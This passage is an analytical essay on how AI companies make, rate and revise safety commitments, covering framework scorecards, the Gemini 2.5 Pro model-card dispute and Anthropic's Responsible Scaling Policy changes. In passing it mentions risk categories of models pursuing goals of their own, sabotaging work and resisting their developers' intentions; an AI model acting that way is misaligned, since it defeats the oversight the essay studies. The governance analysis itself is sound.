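Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

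Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, such as whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. A framework that never mentions this gets 0, one that partly covers it gets 25 or 50, and one that fully covers it gets 100. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

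The overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI down to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. It reflects the methods of nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop them. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. A framework that combined the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the typical company could have promised much more by adopting what others had already written.

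The gap was widest in governance, where a framework combining the best passages would score 75 percent, while the median score was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention an internal audit, although banks and airlines have long had them. No framework scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. This is a harder problem, and there may be few good methods to copy.

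Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, not how companies behaved. A company that promised annual outside audits and never arranged any would therefore score higher than one that had auditors in every month but mentioned them only vaguely. In the actual ratings, xAI was among the four highest scorers on disclosing risk assessments to the public, with 75 percent. Yet in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document describing how a model was built and tested. xAI's framework was still a draft at that point, which gives the company some defence.

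Ambitious text may even be easier to publish for a company that expects never to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42, for instance, scored 90 percent for promising outside audits every year. These companies may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. But a promise to halt a dangerous model demands little from a company that is years away from building one. (SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.)

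### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented argument over whether a company broke its word concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most capable AI, sets out the timeline:

- On 25 March 2025, Google made an "experimental" version of the model available to anyone for free. It published no information about safety tests.
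- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that there was no model card because the release was experimental.
- On 9 April, Google told the magazine Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release. It did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been involved.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card for what was now a "preview" version. The card did not mention outside testers.
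- On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers without naming them.

The card was six pages long, and one governance expert called it "meager" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments.

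Google DeepMind denied this. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But Google also said it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it ran internal tests before the release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The words "as appropriate" allow Google to bring in outside evaluators later or not at all. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the spirit of this clause.

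The accusation is stronger for another clause, in which signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google could have complied by writing that no government had tested the model before release. It left the question unanswered for months, even when reporters asked directly. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google's best defence is that the clause sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for every model. But if a company can explain whenever it likes, outsiders may get the information too late to use it.

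Fortune (2025) also pointed to the 2023 White House commitments, in which Google promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Those commitments set no deadline either. Google's argument that an experimental release doesn't count is weak, because anyone could use the model and Google was advertising its results. If that argument were accepted, a company could postpone its safety report for as long as it called the model "experimental".

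In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would settle future disputes of this kind by letting others check the facts instead of relying on how Google interprets its own terms.

Other companies have used similar room for interpretation. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because the company had more capable ones. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Nolan found it about as thin as Google's first one.

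### The scorecards of 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the development of superintelligence. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

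Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta rose from a D in the previous edition to a D+, while xAI fell from a D to an F. The table shows these grades alongside the companies' record on the Seoul promise and the ratings of their frameworks.

| Company | Framework published | Score for its text (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade in 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
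|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | 33% | C |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 20% | C |
| Amazon, Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final in August | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | By about March 2025 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 2024 | 11% | Not graded |
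| Naver | 2024 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Signed, none by June 2026 | None to score | D- |
| Mistral AI | Signed, none by June 2026 | None to score | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Never signed | None to score | D- |
| DeepSeek | Never signed | None to score | F |

Among the four companies at the bottom of the table, the two that signed at Seoul did no better than the two that never signed. Four companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, especially as three are Chinese and work under different laws. But the result fits the suspicion that signing without adopting a framework changes little.

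The index's reviewers considered safety incidents, military uses and how models perform on safety tests as well as company documents, so the index comes closer to grading conduct than SaferAI's ratings do. It still depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, it records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own survey response.

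Some indicators also measure a company's relationship with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that it organised in 2025. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not in 2026, so a small part of its fall might reflect not answering rather than worse conduct. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published every score with a justification.

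Scorers also have to decide which version of a promise to use, because a company can comply with its current framework while doing less than it promised in an earlier version. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that companies' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes to their frameworks.

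The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites both the White House study and SaferAI's ratings. The White House study scores public disclosures and SaferAI scores the wording of policies, so neither directly measures how well companies manage risk.

### What a better study would compare

All these assessments compare companies with a standard or with one another, not with what they would have done without the promise. Researchers can approximate that, although nobody can observe it.

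One way to estimate the effect of signing is to score the same companies several times and compare how much signatories and non-signatories changed, as the studies of Responsible Care did for chemical plants. Wang and colleagues scored companies only once, at the end of 2024, although companies had signed on three different dates. Scores from before July 2023 would help show whether signatories were already improving faster than non-signatories.

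Researchers can also compare what one company did where it had made a promise with what it did where it hadn't. The White House promise on watermarking covers audio and images but apparently not text. If a company developed tools for all three at the same speed, the promise probably didn't drive the work. If it developed them only for audio and images, the promise might have, though text is also harder to watermark. The comparison at least holds constant the company's size, leadership and general attitude to safety.

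Researchers could also use public dates to count the days between public access to each major model and its first safety report, then compare the delays before and after each promise. OpenAI published a safety report together with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before its first promise to the White House. In 2025 Google took 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. Three releases are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that the promise made reports more prompt. A full count would include companies that never signed and account for how capable each model was.

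Public dates can't show whether a company ran its tests properly or what its managers did with the results. To find out, independent auditors would need access to test logs, internal messages and release schedules. They could check a random sample of a company's promises without warning, so that the company couldn't prepare only the parts it expected them to examine. The most informative cases would be those in which the company had a strong reason to break a promise, such as when a model failed a safety test in the week before its launch. If the company postponed the launch, that would be much better evidence that the promise constrained it than a large number of published model cards.

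Such a study needs a record of what companies did before a promise took effect, which is hard to reconstruct years later. There is still a little time to make one for the Joint Commitment of September 2026, whose first deadline is 31 December. Someone with access to the six companies would have to record now which of the required teams, controls and committees they already have.

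## Revocability: changing or withdrawing a commitment

Most AI companies can rewrite their own promises, so whether a company has kept a promise depends partly on which version is consulted. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A company that changes a promise before acting against it hasn't broken it, but anyone who relied on the old version is in much the same position as if it had.

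### Why it helps to be able to change a promise

Early rules are often wrong. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. A year later it admitted in its online change log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It also concluded that the short interval led its teams to test often instead of testing well, and extended the interval to six months. Without a way to change the rule, the company would have had to choose between poor tests on time and good tests in breach of its policy. But the new rule was also easier to keep, and it came just after the company had missed the old one, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much the change was due to learning rather than convenience.

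The ability to leave also affects what actors are willing to promise. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals by states from multilateral agreements since 1945. Helfer compared exit clauses to insurance. A state that can leave if a treaty turns out badly has less reason not to join, and it may accept stricter obligations. But if leaving is easy, a state may leave as soon as compliance becomes burdensome, and partners who expect this will invest less in the agreement.

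An escape clause is milder than an exit because it lets a party suspend an obligation for a time and then return to it. Under the escape clause in world trade rules, a government may temporarily raise tariffs if a sudden surge of imports seriously harms a domestic industry, but it may have to compensate its trading partners. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments can't predict the political pressure they will face. Using the clause must carry a penalty, though. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause all the time, and if it is too large, they never use it.

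In a made-up example, two AI companies consider promising to delay every release for outside testing. Each would gain 4 a year from the other's delays. Keeping the promise would cost a company 1 in an ordinary year and 40 in a hard one, such as a year in which delay would lose it a huge contract. One year in ten is hard. With no way out of the promise, the average yearly cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9, which is more than 4, so neither company signs.

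Now suppose a company may skip the testing for a year if it gives a fixed sum to charity. If the sum is 10, each company tests in ordinary years and pays in hard ones. Its average cost falls to 1.9, made up of 0.9 for testing and 1 for payments. It gains 3.6 on average because its rival also tests in nine years out of ten, so both companies sign. If the sum were below 1, both would skip the testing every year, and if it were above 27, neither would find it worthwhile to sign. The escape clause therefore leads to testing in nine years out of ten, when a stricter agreement would have led to none.

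The example assumes that a commitment is no more valuable to others in the years when it is hard to keep. This is roughly true of trade, where a surge of imports makes low tariffs painful for a country but no more valuable to its trading partner. It may be false of a promise to hold back dangerous AI models. That promise becomes hard to keep when a company has a model that is both very capable and possibly dangerous, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it. If the companies skip the tests one year in ten, and that is the year of the dangerous model, their testing in the other nine years is worth much less.

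### Why promises tend to fail when they first become costly

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. The policy that was best to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out, even if the government has learned nothing new and its goals haven't changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. Once houses are there, however, its best choice is to protect them. People who foresee this build despite the announcement.

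An AI company can be in a similar position. Suppose it promises to stop training if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The promise helps it recruit cautious researchers and reassures politicians, and, like the Seoul promise, it requires no sacrifice until a model comes near the threshold. By then, the company has already received much of the benefit, and keeping the promise means losing revenue and falling behind competitors. If nothing else has changed, the company is better off revising the promise.

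Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that AI safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains their argument that the investors and suppliers of computing power who fund training runs that cost billions will not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Even a company that started out caring about safety would therefore have to behave like a profit maximiser to keep its funding.

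A time-inconsistent withdrawal can look just like an honest correction, because the company will cite new circumstances either way. Timing offers some evidence, since time-inconsistent withdrawals should cluster just before a rule begins to bind, whereas corrections should come whenever people discover mistakes. Honest learning should also make some rules stricter and others looser. The company's reason is more convincing if it could not have been foreseen when the promise was made.

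### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

#### The promise to pause in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter limits on use. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own.

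The company said it would "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its safeguards. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic tests a model during training, using warning tests that are meant to react somewhat before the model reaches the real threshold.
2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's security is ready, Anthropic activates it and continues.
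3. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic stops training and checks whether the warning was a false alarm. After a false alarm, it designs better tests and updates the policy before continuing.
4. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays on hold until the security is in place. If the model has already passed it, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a later statement for the British government, it called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

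Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to change its commitments in two ways. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, the company might also consider substantially loosening its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments and while making its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too.

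#### Nine versions in under three years

Most of the table below comes from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as the latest on 2 December. The last column is an assessment of the changes, not Anthropic's own label.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Looser or stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The original policy | |
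| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception for careless rivals; a new threshold for models that speed up AI research | Both |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of rivals; new public goals and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
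| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and has to approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons; new rules on when to report on a single model | Unclear |
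| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff guaranteed the full risk report; a duty to disclose redactions | Both |

The wider exception of 2024 matters for the later argument about whether Anthropic broke its word. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards under version 2 if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while the opening page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

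#### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, divides the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic plans to carry out the first group whatever other companies do, including keeping protections at least as strong as level 3 against chemical and biological weapons. The second group contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Several demanding safeguards moved into this group, including security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state from stealing model weights.

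The promise to pause now appears only in an appendix and covers only two situations. First, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In a third situation, where one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a serious effort but not necessarily to delay.

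These situations do not include a close race with at least one careless competitor. In such a race, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay at all. Anthropic says a future in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue is likely enough to prepare for, so the appendix may not apply when it would matter most.

Williams and Freund point out that the default also changed. Under version 2, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under version 3, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about rivals is poor, Anthropic would therefore have kept the strong safeguards under version 2 but can go without them under version 3.

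In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally, and has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its argument relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust both have to approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

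#### How a definition can change a promise

One change in version 3.4 affects several promises at once, although the versions after 3.0 look minor compared with 3.0 itself. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the rate of progress. Under the policy, doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold, so at double the rate it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

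Under Version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make research much faster but something else offsets the gain. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, and AI tools restore it. Researchers are then progressing twice as fast as they would without the tools, but the overall rate hasn't changed. Anthropic reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. This reading is defensible, but the same definition also determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the appendix's promises to delay apply, so narrowing it makes both less likely to take effect.

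#### Anthropic's reasons

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged that the policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to develop filters that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea.

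Anthropic had also expected governments and rivals to respond when a model crossed a threshold, but in practice it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the higher levels were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

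The policy itself adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

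Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". (Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.) Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

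#### The critics' reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change mainly as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Someone commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but not that the policy depended on what rivals did. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that anyone who had put faith in the policy should feel betrayed, and that he himself never had. Another reader asked where Yudkowsky had said in advance that the policy was empty (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the exchange). Hermle and Leicht had put their prediction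 in writing.

The texts support each side on a different point. Karnofsky is right that the policy was always open to amendment, since the 2023 version sets out a procedure for amending it. The claim that Anthropic had always warned about rivals fits version 2 much better than version 1, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency. In version 3.0, Anthropic itself describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so it is understandable that readers thought the policy was unconditional.

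Accounts similarly differ on how firm the promise to pause was. Karnofsky called it "implied", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's early description of the system as one that "implicitly requires" a pause. But the 2023 policy also contains the words "we commit to pause". Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 never uses the word "pause", although Karnofsky considered the change to this promise the biggest change.

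Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new disclosures, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

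#### Learning or time inconsistency?

The timing of some of Anthropic's changes fits time inconsistency. Anthropic relaxed its level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated that standard for the first time eight days later. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it did not avoid the work entirely.

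The argument about competition was also foreseeable. The 2023 footnote gives the danger of a "race to the bottom" as the reason not to lower standards in response to rivals. In 2026 Anthropic used the same danger to argue the opposite. It was harder to foresee how ambiguous the tests would turn out to be, and perhaps how little the US government would do.

Anthropic kept the policy when it first became expensive. It built and paid for the level 3 safeguards, and it kept them in version 3.0. The strictest new rule, version 3.2, gives the trust more power over outside review. A company that only wanted to be free of its promises would not have done this much. The most reasonable conclusion is that the policy held when compliance was expensive but affordable, and that Anthropic withdrew the part that could have stopped it from competing, before that part was tested. Even without that promise,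 Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### OpenAI's adjustment clause and Google's weapons pledge

The main text of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements for a particular kind of risk if another developer releases a system that poses a high risk of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

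As Rosendorff and Milner recommend, this escape clause places a burden on the party that uses it, but the burden is fairly light. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the requirement to stay more protective than the rival can still allow very weak safeguards. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10 and OpenAI is at 8. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 1, OpenAI could go down to 2 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but once one dangerous model is available, each further one may seem to add little risk, and every company in turn can use that argument.

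The clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's version 2 more than the appendix to version 3, because OpenAI starts from its normal safeguards and has to justify lowering them. But an escape clause doesn't constrain a company that can get the same result more easily by changing the rules, and OpenAI can do that by revising the whole framework through its ordinary procedure, which doesn't impose the four conditions.

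Google's February 2025 framework is looser still. In it, Google recommends safeguards for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The framework has no list of conditions like OpenAI's.

On the same day, 4 February 2025, Google withdrew a promise it had made in 2018. Thousands of its employees had protested that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The 2025 version has no such list and instead commits Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Google's James Manyika explained the new principles by pointing to global competition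 for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead.

The pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than any of the safety frameworks has existed. It was unusually clear, but Google could delete it without anyone's consent. The staff who had won it in 2018 had less leverage by 2025, after large layoffs across the industry, and the military market had become more attractive. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships.

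Both companies have since updated their safety frameworks, strengthening them in some ways and weakening them in others. Google DeepMind's now also covers manipulation, models that resist their developers' intentions, and risks from models used only inside the company. But in mid-2026 the institute found that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisers, and it couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to halt a release independently of the executives.

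### The study behind the headlines of July 2026

In July 2026 several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were retreating from their safety promises. Two of these reports, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), are about the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts graded nine companies.

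Its main finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

Retreat was more common than four out of nine suggests, because four of the other five companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had no published safety framework and so had little to weaken. xAI was the only company with a framework that the institute did not accuse of retreating, and the institute's reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" to begin with. A company with no policy has no promise to go back on, which matters when comparing it with a company that has weakened its policy.

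The index is less useful for measuring how far each company retreated. It puts weakened and abandoned pledges in one category, and its grades combine reviewers' judgments on many other subjects. A more rigorous study would list every change between versions of each framework and have people who don't know which company made the change classify it as looser or stricter.

WBUR's report that the companies had "quietly" backed away is a poor description of Anthropic's version 3.0, which the company announced in a long post on the day it took effect. "Quietly" fits the wider pattern better, since Zhu's study of framework revisions found that companies did not identify most material changes in their own accounts.

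### Making withdrawal costly without forbidding it

A company can make it harder to drop a promise for convenience while keeping the freedom to correct its mistakes. The table shows how far three companies had adopted five ways of doing this by late 2026.

| Device | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change takes effect | None required; publication on the same day is enough | No fixed period | No fixed period |
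| Marked-up text, with reasons | Reasons for each version; marked-up text for 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 | Summary of changes; public acknowledgement under the clause on rivals | Summary of changes |
| Approval beyond management | The board decides after consulting the trust | Leadership decides on its safety advisers' recommendation, with a board committee overseeing it | Internal bodies |
| Changes apply only to future models | No | No | No |
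| Loosening harder than tightening | No general rule | In part, through the conditions for matching a rival | No |

#### Notice and marked-up text

A notice period gives other people time to react before a promise ends. If Anthropic had needed to give 90 days' notice of version 3.0, the old promise to pause would have stayed in force until 25 May 2026. Employees and customers could have objected while the company could still change its mind, and rivals could have offered to match the promise. Notice could be a problem if a rule itself turned out to be dangerous, but a company could exempt changes that tighten safeguards. Laws such as California's require companies to publish and justify changes to their frameworks, but they don't provide this warning because a company can publish after the change.

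A redline, a copy of the text with every deletion and addition marked, makes it much harder to drop a clause without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists one for each of its recent small updates but none for version 3.0, the largest change it has made. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so a table of old promises and what became of each would have been more useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does something like this for the company's roadmap, preserving the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or changed. One was to build an automated system for finding weaknesses in the company's filters, which it met in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

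#### Approval and future models

Approval by someone outside management helps only if that person might refuse. Anthropic has to consult the trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent. Version 3.2 gave the trust a veto over who reviews the risk reports. Anthropic could extend that veto to policy changes, or at least to those that weaken the policy.

None of the three companies has promised that changes to its policy will apply only to future models. Under such a promise, the policy in force when a company begins to train a model would govern that model until its retirement. This would address time inconsistency, because a company would gain nothing by rewriting a rule just as a finished model was about to break it. It would have to set the rule before it knew how capable the model would be and how much money was at stake. The promise would also be a fairly light burden,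 because companies now replace their leading models within months and so would have to live with a mistaken rule only briefly.

#### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A company could let its chief executive tighten a safeguard immediately but require a large majority of the board, the consent of an outside body and 60 days' notice to loosen one. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by saying it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. But the roadmap isn't binding, and Anthropic says only that it will try.

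Someone would also have to decide which changes count as loosening. That is easy for a change from three months to six. It is harder for version 3.0, which removed a promise to pause and added regular risk reports, and harder still for a new definition of "highly capable". A company that decides this itself could present almost any package of changes as an overall improvement. One solution would be to judge each promise separately, so that adding a report could never compensate for dropping a pause. Another would be to let the outside body classify the changes and treat a change as loosening whenever its members disagree.

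## Correctable power and unaccountable power

Requiring a notice period or an outside body's consent makes it harder for a company to drop a promise. Neither requirement affects decisions the company made no promises about, such as how fast to build its next model. For those decisions, it matters whether anyone else can correct the company.

Power is correctable if someone other than its holder can contest or reverse the holder's decisions, or take the power away. It is unaccountable if its holder does not have to answer to anyone who can impose a consequence. Most correctable power is also accountable, but a court may cancel a minister's decision without the minister facing any consequence. A board may dismiss a chief executive for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it cannot undo the release, because thousands of people already have copies.

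### From Popper to a four-question test

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that Plato had misdirected political philosophy by asking who should rule. The answer is bound to be something like "the wisest" or "the best", which is hard to dispute but little help when the rulers turn out to be neither. Popper preferred to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Part of his answer was a formal method for dismissing rulers "without bloodshed" (quoted in United States Studies Centre, *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*).

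Popper also pointed out that nobody's power is completely unchecked. Even a tyrant depends on secret police and hangmen, and has to make concessions to them. An AI company similarly depends on its researchers and its chip supplier. This dependence limits power but may not protect the people subject to it, since a tyrant's police can demand better pay without making prisoners any safer.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, without the other having any control over that power, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master who leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, on this view, even a benevolent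 governor dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. A developer with an excellent safety record could therefore still dominate the people its models affect.

Pettit's standard can be met even though almost everybody can harm somebody, because domination is power without legal or democratic controls. A driver could run over a pedestrian, for example, but the driver is subject to traffic laws and courts, and the pedestrian has some say over those laws as a voter.

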